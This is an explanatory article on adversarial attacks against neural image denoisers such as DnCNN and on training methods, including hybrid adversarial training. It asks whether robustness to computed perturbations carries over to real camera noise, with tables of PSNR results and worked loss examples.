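# Adversarial training for image denoisers and its effect on noise not seen in training

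## What does a denoiser learn, and what can robustness mean for it?

An image denoiser is a program that estimates a clean image from a noisy one. Digital cameras use denoisers because their sensors add random error to the light measurements, and medical imaging uses them for similar reasons. Most current denoisers are neural networks, which learn from pairs of noisy and clean images.

As with image classifiers, anyone with access to a denoising network's parameters can compute a faint pattern that, when added to the input, spoils the output far more than random noise of the same strength would. The usual remedy is adversarial training, which adds such patterns to the training images and recomputes them as the network changes. Researchers disagree about whether this also helps a denoiser remove kinds of noise absent from its training images, such as real camera noise after training on artificial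 noise alone. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported a large gain in *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Image Denoising*, while work from 2024 reported a loss.

### Learning to remove Gaussian noise

The standard model of a noisy picture is

y = x + v

where x is the clean image, a list of m pixel values, v is the noise and y is what the denoiser receives. In the simplest case v is white Gaussian noise: every pixel gets its own independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero, whatever the picture shows. The standard deviation of that distribution is the noise level. On the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), a level of 25/255 means a typical error of 25 grey levels per pixel. Training pairs for this kind of noise cost nothing, since a computer can add as much of it as anyone likes to a clean photograph.

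Training adjusts the network f to minimize the squared error ‖f(y) − x‖², averaged over the training pairs. Many clean images could have produced a given y, and an ideal network would output their average, weighted by each image's probability given y, because that average has the lowest expected squared error. The weights depend on how plausible x is as a clean image and on how likely the difference y − x is under the training noise. The best output for the same y therefore changes when the noise distribution changes, and a network trained on Gaussian noise has the Gaussian assumption built into it.

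*Beyond a Gaussian Denoiser* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2016) introduced DnCNN, the network used in most of the later experiments on attacks. It is a plain stack of convolutional layers. At every pixel, each layer but the last computes 64 weighted sums over a 3×3 neighbourhood and sets negative results to zero. The middle layers also rescale their values to keep training stable. The last layer outputs an estimate R(y) of the noise, which is subtracted from the noisy input y to give the denoised picture, f(y) = y − R(y). Predicting the noise instead of the picture leaves the training objective unchanged, because the two errors differ only in sign. Each extra layer widens the input region that can influence an output pixel, from 35×35 pixels with 17 layers to 41×41 with 20.

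Zhang and colleagues trained a 17-layer version of DnCNN for one noise level at a time and a 20-layer version, DnCNN-B, on levels from 0 to 55. DnCNN-B is a blind denoiser, meaning it doesn't need the noise level as an input. Yan and colleagues trained the same way, with levels drawn at random between 0 and a maximum ε, usually 25/255.

Researchers score denoisers by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of the mean squared error per pixel (MSE):

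PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A picture with noise of 25/255 and no denoising has an MSE of 25² = 625, and 65,025 / 625 is about 104, which is 20.2 decibels (dB). Halving the squared error adds 3 dB, and a gain of 1 dB means about a fifth less squared error. On 68 test photographs with noise of 25/255, DnCNN-B averaged 29.16 dB, which is roughly an eighth of the original squared error, or about 9 grey levels per pixel. The version trained for that level alone reached 29.23 dB, so being blind to the noise level made very little difference. BM3D, the standard method before neural networks, which filters similar patches of an image together, reached 28.57 dB. Zhang and colleagues noted that few methods had beaten BM3D by more than 0.3 dB on average, so differences that look small on this scale can matter.

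### Adversarial training for classifiers

Adversarial training comes from image classification, where the network's output is a label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed the weakness of classifiers to the way small changes add up in a weighted sum. If every one of n pixels changes by a tiny amount, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, all the changes push the sum the same way. Their total effect grows with n, although no single pixel changes visibly. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel.

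Their attack applies this idea to a whole network in one step, using the sign of the gradient, that is, the direction in which each pixel would have to change to raise the network's error. On handwritten digits it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images. They then trained on a loss with two parts,

w · loss(clean image) + (1 − w) · loss(attacked image)

with w = 0.5, and recomputed the attack against the current network throughout. The error on attacked digits fell to 17.9%. Adding or subtracting the same amount at random from each pixel during training left it at 86.2%.

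Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the goal into one formula:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of loss(θ, image + δ, label) ]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and S is the set of permitted perturbations δ, such as all those that change no pixel by more than 8 out of 255. The inner problem is to find the worst perturbation of each image, and the outer problem is to find the parameters that do best against those perturbations.

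Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in S and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. It takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point of S if the step has left the set, and repeats. The network is then trained on the attacked image with the correct label. To check that PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find much higher losses, but it does not rule out that higher losses exist in S.

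Adversarial training protected the classifier but lowered its accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step attack. On clean images it scored 87.3%, against 95.2% for the same network after normal training. They trained it on attacked images only. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) found that training on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images better preserved accuracy on clean ones, and Yan and colleagues later built a mixed loss for denoisers, called hybrid adversarial training. Adversarial training also takes more computation, roughly K + 1 times as much as normal training when it uses K PGD steps per image, as *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) estimates.

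According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), PGD training protects classifiers mainly against the types of attack used in training. If this protection does not reliably extend to other kinds of computed perturbation, adversarial training may not protect denoisers against camera noise either.

### What changes when the output is an image

For a denoiser, Yan and colleagues replaced the classification loss with the squared distance between output and clean image:

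min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² ]

The budget ρ limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values), and ρ/√m gives its typical size per pixel. In this version of the attack, the perturbation must also average zero, because a uniform shift only brightens or darkens the picture.

The formula is much the same as before, but the ideal is different. A classifier divides the space of images into labelled regions, and Mądry and colleagues pictured robust training as bending the boundaries until no permitted perturbation can move an image across one. A perfect classifier gives the same answer throughout the permitted set. A denoiser has no such boundaries, and a constant answer would be wrong, because the attacked input y + δ could also come from a slightly different clean image, x + δ, with the original noise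 v. If δ resembles faint texture, a denoiser that erased it here would have to erase real texture elsewhere. Some loss under attack is therefore unavoidable, and robustness depends on how many decibels the denoiser loses.

The input is also noisy before the attack begins. Gaussian noise of 25/255 is larger per pixel than the perturbations in most tests, yet the network removes most of it. Goodfellow and colleagues' arithmetic explains how a smaller perturbation can do more harm. An output pixel of DnCNN-B depends on 41 × 41 = 1,681 input pixels. If the network is approximately linear for small changes, a perturbation aligned with the weights moves that output pixel up to √1,681 = 41 times as far as random noise of equal size typically does. No perturbation can align with the weights of every output pixel at once, so the average damage over a whole picture is less than 41 times as large.

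### Three meanings of robustness

People call a denoiser robust for at least three different reasons, and the dispute over camera noise turns on keeping them apart.

Robustness to attacks means that the output stays good even when someone computes the worst perturbation within a size limit and adds it to the input. Robustness to unfamiliar noise levels concerns the strength of ordinary noise, as when a denoiser trained only at noise level 25/255 receives a picture at 50/255. Blind training addresses this by covering a range of levels, so the difficulty returns only above the range's maximum, ε. Robustness to unseen noise concerns the type of noise, meaning its distribution, whether it is correlated between pixels, and whether it depends on the picture. Noise is unseen if its type was absent from the training images, even if its level was familiar.

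Carry-over is the claim that training for robustness to attacks also improves robustness to unseen noise. The two kinds of robustness are easy to confuse. Yan's doctoral thesis, *Towards Adversarial Robustness of Deep Vision Algorithms* (2022), presented attacks as a way to examine how sensitive a network is to any type of input noise. This is sound within the attack budget, because if the worst perturbation does little harm, so does every other perturbation within that budget. But an image with camera noise may lie outside the small budget around every training image, and then the guarantee doesn't cover it.

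An unfamiliar type of noise does not always cause trouble. Yan and colleagues took a denoiser trained only on Gaussian noise and tested it on uniform noise, in which all values between two limits are equally likely. At a level of 25/255, it averaged 29.15 dB on greyscale photographs with uniform noise and 29.16 dB with Gaussian noise, so the shape of the distribution made practically no difference. But in this uniform noise, as in white Gaussian noise, each pixel's error is independent of the picture and of the errors in neighbouring pixels, whereas in camera noise it depends on both.

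### Why camera noise is different

The largest departure comes from the random arrival of photons at the sensor. Their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so bright areas carry more noise in absolute terms than dark ones. *Real-world Noisy Image Denoising* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds other sources of noise: heat in the sensor chip, errors in reading out the voltage, rounding to whole numbers, and fixed-pattern noise, caused by individual pixels responding slightly differently to the same light.

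Processing inside the camera then changes the noise. Most sensors record only one colour at each pixel, and the camera fills in the other two from neighbouring pixels, which spreads a single error over several places. Further steps adjust the colours, fit them into the range that the file format can store, and compress the brightness scale. In *A Holistic Approach to Cross-Channel Image Noise Modeling*, Nam, Hwang and colleagues (2016) photographed a static scene 1,000 times with a camera that saved unprocessed, processed and compressed files, and computed how the errors in red, green and blue varied together. The errors were independent across channels in the unprocessed files. After processing they were clearly correlated, and their variance no longer rose simply with brightness. JPEG compression, which processes an image in blocks of 8×8 pixels, also made the noise depend on content, so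 that two pixels of identical colour had different noise when their surroundings differed.

Noise varies from one sensor to the next, so adapting a learned denoiser to a new camera may require new training data, as *Unprocessing Images for Learned Raw Denoising* points out. Xu and colleagues, summarising *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs* (2017), reported that BM3D clearly outperformed several methods on real photographs, even though those methods did well on synthetic noise.

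### The test sets

Researchers create synthetic noisy images by adding noise of a chosen type and level to clean images. Set12 has 12 well-known greyscale test images. Set68 has 68 greyscale natural photographs from the Berkeley segmentation dataset, and Yan and colleagues use the name BSD68 for the colour versions of the same photographs. Kodak24 has 24 colour photographs.

Photos with real camera noise have no clean original, so researchers have to construct a reference. They usually photograph a motionless scene many times and average the shots. Averaging 500 shots reduces independent random errors by a factor of about 22, but it does not remove fixed-pattern noise, which is the same in every shot.

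PolyU, which Xu and colleagues built in this way, has 100 crops of 512×512 pixels from 40 scenes and five cameras. CC, which comes from photographs by Nam and colleagues, has only 15 such crops from three cameras, and Xu and colleagues criticised it for showing mostly printed pictures. *A High-Quality Denoising Dataset for Smartphone Cameras* (Abdelhamed, Lin and Brown, 2018) introduced SIDD, which covers ten scenes and five smartphones. *Self2Self+* (2023) tested on 1,280 patches of 256×256 pixels from SIDD's validation set. Smartphones have small apertures and sensors, so their pictures are noisier than those from the larger cameras used for PolyU and CC. A PSNR on SIDD is therefore comparable with other results on SIDD, but hardly with a PSNR on PolyU.

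## How is a denoiser attacked, and how badly does it fail?

Attacks on classifiers usually start from a clean image, but a denoiser's input is normally already noisy. Yan and colleagues therefore designed the observation-based zero-mean attack (ObsAtk), which adds its perturbation to the noisy image. It is a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) and needs the network's parameters, the noisy image and the clean original. Few real attackers would have the clean original, so ObsAtk mainly tests how much a small change to a given noisy image can worsen the denoiser's output.

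### ObsAtk step by step

ObsAtk searches for the perturbation δ that maximizes the squared error ‖f(y + δ) − x‖² within the budget ρ and with a mean of zero. The search starts at δ = 0. This works because the denoised picture f(y) already differs from x, so the squared error generally has a nonzero gradient there. Each round then consists of four operations:

1. Compute the gradient of the squared error with respect to δ, multiply it by a step size and add it to δ.
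2. Subtract the mean of δ from every pixel of δ.
3. If ‖δ‖ is larger than ρ, multiply δ by ρ/‖δ‖.
4. Where y + δ lies outside the permitted range of pixel values, move it to the nearest permitted value, and take the remaining difference from y as the new δ.

For a four-pixel image and a budget of ρ = 2, the gradient step might give δ = (3, 1, −1, 5). Subtracting the mean of 2 leaves (1, −1, −3, 3). This vector has length √20, or about 4.47, which is over the budget. Multiplying it by 2/4.47 gives (0.45, −0.45, −1.34, 1.34), which has length 2 and still averages zero. The root-mean-square change per pixel is 2/√4, or one grey level.

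Clipping can move the mean of δ slightly away from zero. If the fourth pixel of y is already at 255, the maximum, clipping removes the 1.34 added to it, and the mean of δ becomes about −0.34. In a real photograph, this affects only pixels close to black or white.

The second operation rules out uniform shifts in brightness, which lower PSNR sharply. If an attack raised every pixel by 5 grey levels and the denoiser passed the shift on unchanged, the mean squared error would rise by 25. For a picture denoised to 31.68 dB, whose mean squared error is about 44, PSNR would fall by almost 2 dB, to 29.7 dB. Yan and colleagues also wanted the perturbation to average zero, as researchers usually assume natural noise does.

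Operations 2 and 3 are projections: each moves δ to the nearest point that satisfies one of the conditions. Doing two projections in sequence doesn't usually give the nearest point that satisfies both, but Yan and colleagues proved that it does here. The vectors that average zero form a plane through the origin (strictly a hyperplane, with m − 1 dimensions), and the vectors within the budget form a ball centred on the origin. Write δ′ for δ after subtraction of its mean. The line from δ to δ′ is perpendicular to the plane, so for any point z in the plane Pythagoras' theorem gives

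‖δ − z‖² = ‖δ − δ′‖² + ‖δ′ − z‖²

The first term on the right is the same for every z, so the permitted point nearest to δ is also the one nearest to δ′. If δ′ lies outside the ball, the nearest point of the ball is on the line from δ′ to the origin. That line lies in the plane because scaling a zero-mean vector leaves its mean at zero.

Scaling before subtracting the mean would leave part of the attack's budget unused. In the four-pixel case, scaling first would shrink (3, 1, −1, 5), which has length 6, to (1, 0.33, −0.33, 1.67). Subtracting the mean would then leave (0.33, −0.33, −1, 1), which meets both conditions but has length 1.49, about a quarter below the budget.

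### How much noise the attacked image contains

Adding a perturbation to a noisy image may increase the total noise, and any denoiser does worse on noisier images. To avoid this effect, Yan and colleagues fixed the total noise level and reduced the Gaussian noise by the perturbation budget. For a total level of 15/255 and a budget of 5/255 per pixel, they added Gaussian noise of only 10/255. The combined noise stays within 15/255, apart from small random variation in the Gaussian part, because the length of a sum of two vectors is never greater than the sum of their lengths.

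In most cases it is probably well below that. If the noise and the perturbation are nearly orthogonal, their sizes combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle:

√(10² + 5²) ≈ 11.2

Two unrelated patterns with many thousands of pixels are almost always close to orthogonal. A perturbation computed from the noisy image depends on the noise, so near-orthogonality is an assumption here, but the limit of 15/255 holds at any angle. Yan and colleagues therefore understated the damage by comparing an attacked image containing perhaps 11/255 of noise with an ordinary one containing 15/255. Judging by DnCNN's scores at 25/255 and 15/255, it would reach roughly 33 dB on Gaussian noise of 11/255, while the score in the comparison is 31.68 dB.

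### What ObsAtk does to a normally trained DnCNN

Yan and colleagues ran ObsAtk for five rounds against DnCNN networks trained normally on Gaussian noise. The following table gives the average PSNR in decibels. The last three columns are for attacks with budgets of 3, 5 and 7 grey levels per pixel.

| Test set | Total noise level | Gaussian | Uniform | Budget 3 | Budget 5 | Budget 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
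| Set68 (grey) | 15/255 | 31.68 | 31.68 | 27.98 | 26.66 | 26.08 |
| Set68 (grey) | 25/255 | 29.16 | 29.15 | 26.20 | 24.26 | 23.12 |
| Set12 (grey) | 15/255 | 32.78 | 32.81 | 28.50 | 26.91 | 26.25 |
| Set12 (grey) | 25/255 | 30.39 | 30.41 | 26.51 | 24.32 | 22.96 |
| BSD68 (colour) | 15/255 | 33.98 | 33.93 | 31.09 | 29.31 | 27.84 |
| BSD68 (colour) | 25/255 | 31.25 | 31.17 | 28.93 | 27.44 | 26.08 |
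| Kodak24 (colour) | 15/255 | 34.77 | 34.73 | 31.54 | 29.55 | 28.00 |
| Kodak24 (colour) | 25/255 | 32.20 | 32.13 | 29.57 | 27.87 | 26.37 |

On Set68 at 15/255, the score falls from 31.68 dB to 26.66 dB with a budget of 5 and to 26.08 dB with a budget of 7. The typical error per pixel rises from 6.7 grey levels to 11.8 and 12.7, respectively. If the perturbation is nearly orthogonal to the noise, the attacked input with a budget of 5 is only about 11.2 grey levels from the clean picture, so the denoised picture would be slightly worse than the noisy one.

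Uniform noise, by contrast, costs at most 0.08 dB compared with Gaussian noise on any of the four test sets.

With a budget of 7, the losses in the table range from 5.2 to 7.4 dB. At a total noise level of 15/255, raising the budget from 5 to 7 adds little to the loss on the greyscale sets, partly because a budget of 7 leaves only 8/255 of Gaussian noise. Yan and colleagues trained each network three times, and the scores under attack had standard deviations of at most 0.18 dB, so the weakness isn't an accident of one training run. In their example photograph, noise remains on a roof and false contours appear in the sky.

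Five rounds of gradient steps may not find the worst perturbations, so the scores are upper limits on these networks' worst-case performance.

### Denoising-PGD and the weakness of blind denoisers

Ning, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack*, attacked a wider range of denoisers. Their method, denoising-PGD, also maximizes the distance between the output and the clean image, but it limits the change at each pixel instead of the total length of the perturbation. In the main experiments, the limit was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 3 grey levels. The attack starts with a small random change and takes five steps, each of which moves every pixel by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The perturbation doesn't need to have zero mean, and it is added on top of the full Gaussian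 noise of 25/255.

Ning and colleagues also perturbed a clean image by up to 40 grey levels. This did little damage in their example, whereas a perturbation of 3 grey levels on a noisy image did a good deal. They concluded that the attack works on the noise and not on the content of the picture. One example is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it supports the decision to start from noisy images.

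Ning and colleagues compared blind denoisers with non-blind ones, which are either trained for one noise level or receive the level as an input. DnCNN, ECNDNet and FFDNet are non-blind networks. DPIR is a plug-and-play method, which runs a trained denoiser repeatedly inside an optimization algorithm. DeamNet is an unfolding method, which turns the steps of such an algorithm into network layers. DnCNN-B and RDDCNN-B are blind. The table shows how many decibels each lost on Set12, first under perturbations computed for the denoiser itself, then under perturbations computed for DnCNN and for DnCNN-B. A dash means there is no average for Set12.

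| Denoiser | Own perturbations | Perturbations for DnCNN | Perturbations for DnCNN-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DnCNN | 0.94 | (own) | – |
| ECNDNet | 0.87 | – | 0.11 |
| FFDNet | – | 0.7 | −0.07 (a gain) |
| DeamNet | 1.27 | – | 0.15 |
| DPIR | 2.14 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| RDDCNN-B | 3.80 | – | 2.61 |
| DnCNN-B | 4.53 | 0.7 | 4.01 (own) |

DnCNN-B loses 4.53 dB under its own attack in one experiment and 4.01 dB in another. It scores about 25.8 dB on attacked images in both, but its score on ordinary Gaussian noise is 30.31 dB in the first and 29.78 dB in the second. Because baselines vary by half a decibel, differences of a tenth of a decibel between models mean very little.

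The gap between blind and non-blind networks is much too large to come from this. DnCNN and DnCNN-B have nearly the same design, yet the blind version, DnCNN-B, loses more than four times as many decibels. This is probably because a blind network has to estimate from the image itself how much of the variation is noise, and a perturbation can distort that estimate. Ning and colleagues did not test this explanation. The DnCNN networks that Yan and colleagues tested with ObsAtk were also blind, so a denoiser built for a single known noise level would probably have lost less.

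### Perturbations that work on several denoisers

The last two columns of the table concern attack transferability, which is how well a perturbation computed for one denoiser works against another. Transferability matters because an attacker who cannot see a network's parameters could compute a perturbation on a different network and try it on the target.

Perturbations computed for DnCNN lowered the average scores of FFDNet, DnCNN-B and DPIR by 0.7 to 0.9 dB, nearly as much as they lowered DnCNN's own. Perturbations computed for DnCNN-B lowered the score of the other blind network, RDDCNN-B, by 2.61 dB but barely affected the four non-blind methods. In a smaller experiment with three colour images and a limit of about 14 grey levels per pixel, perturbations computed for FFDNet lowered its score by 0.93 dB. With the same perturbations, DPIR and another plug-and-play method, CurvPnP, lost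 about 1.1 dB each, and two blind networks lost 0.3 to 0.4 dB.

Ning and colleagues wrote that all these models share almost the same set of adversarial images, and repeated the claim in the journal version, *Evaluating similitude and robustness of deep image denoising models via adversarial attack* (2026). The 2023 experiments support the claim among non-blind methods, but not between blind and non-blind ones. Their own similarity measure shows the same difference. It compares how two denoisers respond to small changes of the input in different directions, where 1 means the responses match completely. DnCNN and ECNDNet score 0.97, and the two blind networks score 0.83 with each other, but the non-blind DnCNN and the blind DnCNN-B score only 0.51.

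In a follow-up, *Adversarial Transferability in Deep Denoising Models* (2024), Ning, Sun and colleagues first tested whether the networks are vulnerable to the same perturbations because their designs are alike. DnCNN is a convolutional network, whereas SwinIR is a transformer, which weights parts of the image according to how they relate to each other. Perturbations computed for DnCNN lowered SwinIR's average on Set12 from 30.4 to 29.4 dB, and on one picture, of a house, from 34.2 to 31.9 dB. CTNet, which combines a transformer with convolutional layers, fell from 30.83 to 29.71 dB. DnCNN itself fell by 0.88 dB under the same attack, less than either of the others, so their different designs did not protect them.

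Ning and colleagues next trained one DnCNN on pictures of animals and another on landscapes. Perturbations computed for either network also worked on the other, so shared training pictures are unlikely to explain the shared weakness. They attributed it instead to the Gaussian noise that all these networks learn to remove. Because Gaussian noise in many dimensions has an almost constant length, they argued, training never covers noise that is slightly longer.

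Their evidence includes a map of the inputs around each noisy image. To make it, they moved the image by up to the length of a perturbation computed for DnCNN, within the plane containing the directions of that perturbation and the Gaussian noise. The output became clearly worse when the image moved roughly parallel to the noise, but not when it moved at 90 to 270 degrees to the noise. The same pattern appeared for six denoisers and every picture in Set12.

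This map has a simpler explanation, at least in part. A perturbation of 3/255 in the direction of the image's own noise raises the noise level from 25/255 to 28/255, and one in the opposite direction lowers it to 22/255. Judging by DnCNN's scores in Yan and colleagues' test, an increase to 28/255 would lower a blind DnCNN's score by about half a decibel even if the extra noise were random. Every denoiser should therefore do worse on one side of the map and no worse on the other, even if it has no special weakness.

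The same effect may account for part of the 0.7 to 1.0 dB lost to transferred perturbations, since denoising-PGD, unlike ObsAtk, does not reduce the Gaussian noise to compensate for the perturbation. It cannot account for all of the loss, because Ning and colleagues reported in 2023 that the networks removed ordinary Gaussian noise at the level of the attacked images as well as they normally do. It also cannot explain the 4 dB that DnCNN-B loses to perturbations computed against it, since a network trained on a range of noise levels would lose far less from a slightly higher level.

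### BM3D under attack

Ning and colleagues also tested BM3D, an older patch-based method that doesn't use a neural network, on two images with perturbations computed for DnCNN. The PSNR of its output fell by 0.06 dB on one image and 0.22 dB on the other, and they concluded that BM3D resists adversarial attacks.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it tested BM3D only on perturbations computed against DnCNN's parameters. Withstanding another denoiser's perturbations does not establish robustness. ECNDNet lost only 0.11 dB to perturbations computed for DnCNN-B, but 0.87 dB to perturbations computed for ECNDNet itself. A direct attack on BM3D is harder to compute because the method selects similar patches and sets small coefficients to zero, and these all-or-nothing decisions do not give a useful gradient everywhere. An attacker would have to approximate them with smooth functions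 or search without gradients. BM3D's worst case is unknown until someone does this. Its small losses on two images show only that perturbations that harm DnCNN do not necessarily harm BM3D.

### Tests of newer networks

Researchers have published few direct attacks on the newest denoisers, and there seem to be no comparable figures yet for denoisers based on diffusion models, which build up an image by removing noise in many small steps. For transformers, the most relevant recent work is *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026). Shukla and Nair reported that the same small perturbation of the input can change the output of DnCNN and of Restormer, a transformer for image restoration, more than it changes the output of their own network.

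Shukla and Nair built that network to be contractive, which means that for any two inputs a and b

‖f(a) − f(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖, with L smaller than 1

A perturbation can then never move the output by more than its own length. The normally trained DnCNN that Yan and colleagues tested lacks this property. Under an attack with a budget of 5 on Set68, its typical error was 11.8 grey levels. The remaining Gaussian noise of 10/255 would have caused an error of less than 6.7 grey levels on its own, since 6.7 is the error for the stronger noise of 15/255. The attack must therefore have moved the output by more than 5 grey levels per pixel, which is more than it changed the input.

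Making a denoiser contractive lowers its quality on ordinary noise. On the colour version of the Berkeley photographs with Gaussian noise of 25/255, Shukla and Nair's network reached 29.78 dB, against 30.72 dB for DnCNN and 30.90 dB for Restormer, all trained on the same images. The guarantee also allows considerable damage. A score of 29.78 dB corresponds to a typical error of 8.3 grey levels, which a perturbation of 5 grey levels per pixel could raise to 13.3, or 25.7 dB, without breaking the bound. An actual attack would probably do less damage, but the bound alone rules out only losses greater than about 4 dB for a perturbation of this size.

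Shukla and Nair used ordinary image processing to illustrate the sensitivity of the other two networks. In their examples, mild JPEG compression of the input, at 90% quality, visibly reduced Restormer's output quality, and storing the colour information at a lower resolution did the same to DnCNN's. These changes are closer to what happens inside a camera than any computed perturbation, but a few example pictures do not show how common such failures are.

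Work on removing haze from outdoor photographs suggests that transformers can be sensitive to very small regions of the input. In *Fine-Tuning Adversarially-Robust Transformers for Single-Image Dehazing* (2025), an attack that changed a single pixel lowered the networks' PSNR by 1 to 2.84 dB. An error at one pixel hardly affects the average error over a whole photograph, so the damage must have spread well beyond that pixel. In DnCNN-B, one changed pixel can affect an area of at most 41×41 pixels. It is unclear whether transformer denoisers are as vulnerable to single-pixel attacks as dehazing networks, because haze removal depends much more than noise removal on the overall brightness and contrast of a scene.

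## How are clean and adversarial images combined in training?

A denoiser can learn from ordinary noisy images y and from adversarial ones, y′ = y + δ, where δ is the adversarial perturbation, with the clean image x as the target for both. Researchers have trained denoisers on y′ alone, on equal numbers of both, and on y with a penalty for the distance between the outputs f(y) and f(y′). The choice affects how well the denoiser still removes ordinary noise and what kind of stability it gains.

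### Training on attacked images only

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Image Destruction*, attacked 16 networks for five tasks, including denoising, deblurring and colouring black-and-white pictures. They then tried defences designed for classifiers, including adversarial training. They wrote little about the training procedure beyond naming the attack, I-FGSM, which repeatedly applies Goodfellow and colleagues' sign-of-the-gradient step. Yan and colleagues described the procedure as training on adversarial data alone and tested it on denoisers as vanilla adversarial training (vAT).

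Adversarial-only training follows the min-max formula for denoisers, with a computed perturbation in place of the exact maximum:

min over θ of the average of ‖f(y′) − x‖²

Each update has four steps:

1. Take a batch of clean patches and add Gaussian noise, which gives y.
2. Attack the current network to find δ for each patch, and form y′ = y + δ.
3. Denoise y′ and compute ‖f(y′) − x‖².
4. Holding δ fixed, change θ slightly in the direction that lowers this error.

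The perturbation δ also depends on θ, because different networks are vulnerable to different perturbations, but step 4 leaves out this dependence. The omission does no harm if δ is the worst permitted perturbation, because a slight change in δ then barely changes the error.

The drawback of this recipe is that the network never trains on images with only Gaussian noise, because a computed perturbation is always added. Strictly speaking, plain Gaussian noise is then a type not seen in training. This matters most when the Gaussian noise is weak. If its level is drawn uniformly between 0 and 25/255 and the perturbation has a size of 5/255 per pixel, the Gaussian noise is weaker than the perturbation in a fifth of the training images.

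Choi and colleagues pointed out that any such side effect matters more when the output is an image. A classifier will usually return the same label after a slight change to its input or parameters, whereas a restored image shows every change. This is a good reason to keep ordinary noisy images in the training set.

### Equal numbers of ordinary and attacked images

Ning and colleagues did this in 2023 by mixing Gaussian noisy images and attacked images in a ratio of 1:1. They computed the attacked images with denoising-PGD at the same settings as in their main attacks. They did not write out a training loss, but with the usual squared error the mixture amounts to

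min over θ of the average of [ ½‖f(y) − x‖² + ½‖f(y′) − x‖² ]

This has the same form as Goodfellow and colleagues' loss for classifiers with w = 0.5. The training loop becomes:

1. Add Gaussian noise to the clean patches to obtain y.
2. Compute δ with five attack steps and form y′.
3. Put y and y′ into the training data in equal numbers, each with x as its target.
4. Update θ to lower the average squared error over both.

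Ning and colleagues do not make clear whether they recomputed the attacked images as the network changed or prepared them once in advance. With a fixed set, a network can learn to remove the perturbations that harmed its earlier version and develop new weaknesses that never appear in training. Only repeated attacks on the current network approximate the min-max problem.

The mixture pulls both outputs towards x, and so it also pulls them towards each other. An algebraic identity shows how strongly:

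½‖f(y) − x‖² + ½‖f(y′) − x‖² = ‖½(f(y) + f(y′)) − x‖² + ¼‖f(y) − f(y′)‖²

The right-hand side contains the error of the average of the two outputs and ¼ of the squared distance between them. Researchers cannot adjust the weight of that distance separately. Frequency mixup, a later method for training on real camera noise, mixes images in the frequency domain instead of combining losses.

### Hybrid adversarial training

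Yan and colleagues gave the distance between the outputs its own weight in hybrid adversarial training (HAT). Apart from a constant factor of ½, the loss for one image is

L = 1/(1+α) · ‖f(y) − x‖² + α/(1+α) · ‖f(y) − f(y′)‖²

The first part is the reconstruction term, which is the usual training loss on ordinary noisy images. The second is the movement penalty, which grows with the distance the attack moves the output. The weights of the two terms always add up to 1, and α sets the balance between them. Each term has a weight of ½ when α = 1, and the penalty's weight rises to ⅔ when α = 2.

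1. Draw a noise level between 0 and the maximum for each clean patch and add Gaussian noise of that level to obtain y.
2. Run ObsAtk against the current network, with the clean patch as its reference, and form y′.
3. Denoise both y and y′ and compute L.
4. Update θ to lower the average of L.

Only the reconstruction term contains the clean image x. The movement penalty falls whether f(y′) moves towards f(y) or f(y) moves towards the worse output f(y′). The reconstruction term limits the second effect by keeping f(y) near x.

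A hypothetical pixel with a true value of 100 shows how the recipes differ. The table gives each loss for three possible pairs of outputs.

| Output for y | Output for y′ | Adversarial-only | Equal mixture | HAT, α = 1 | HAT, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 104 | 112 | 144 | 80 | 40 | 48 |
| 104 | 96 | 16 | 16 | 40 | 48 |
| 128 | 128 | 784 | 784 | 392 | 261 |

In the second row, the attack moves the pixel from 4 levels too bright to 4 levels too dark. The error stays the same size, so the attack does not raise the loss in adversarial-only training or the equal mixture. HAT's loss is the same as in the first row because the output moves equally far in both.

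The denoiser in the third row outputs 128 whatever the input. Its HAT loss falls as α grows, equals the first row's at α = 12, and is lower than the first row's above that.

According to Yan and colleagues, setting α = 0 removes the penalty and reduces HAT to normal training, which leaves the denoiser vulnerable. If α is very large, they noted, the reconstruction term has little effect, and training can end in a trivial solution, such as a denoiser that outputs the same image for every input. Attacks cannot change that output, so the penalty is zero.

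A simple linear denoiser shows what happens in between. Suppose that f leaves the average brightness unchanged and multiplies every pixel's deviation from it by a fixed number c. Let s be the standard deviation of these deviations in the clean picture, σ the noise level and r = ρ/√m the attack budget per pixel. A zero-mean perturbation that uses the whole budget moves the output by c·r per pixel, whatever its pattern. Multiplied by 1 + α, the expected loss per pixel is then

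(1 − c)²s² + c²σ² + αc²r²

and its minimum is at

c = s² / (s² + σ² + αr²)

The penalty therefore changes c as much as adding αr² to the noise variance would. With s = 20, σ = 15 and r = 5 grey levels, c falls from 0.64 at α = 0 to 0.62 at α = 1 and 0.59 at α = 2. At α = 100 it is 0.13, and the denoiser removes nearly all the contrast in the picture along with the noise.

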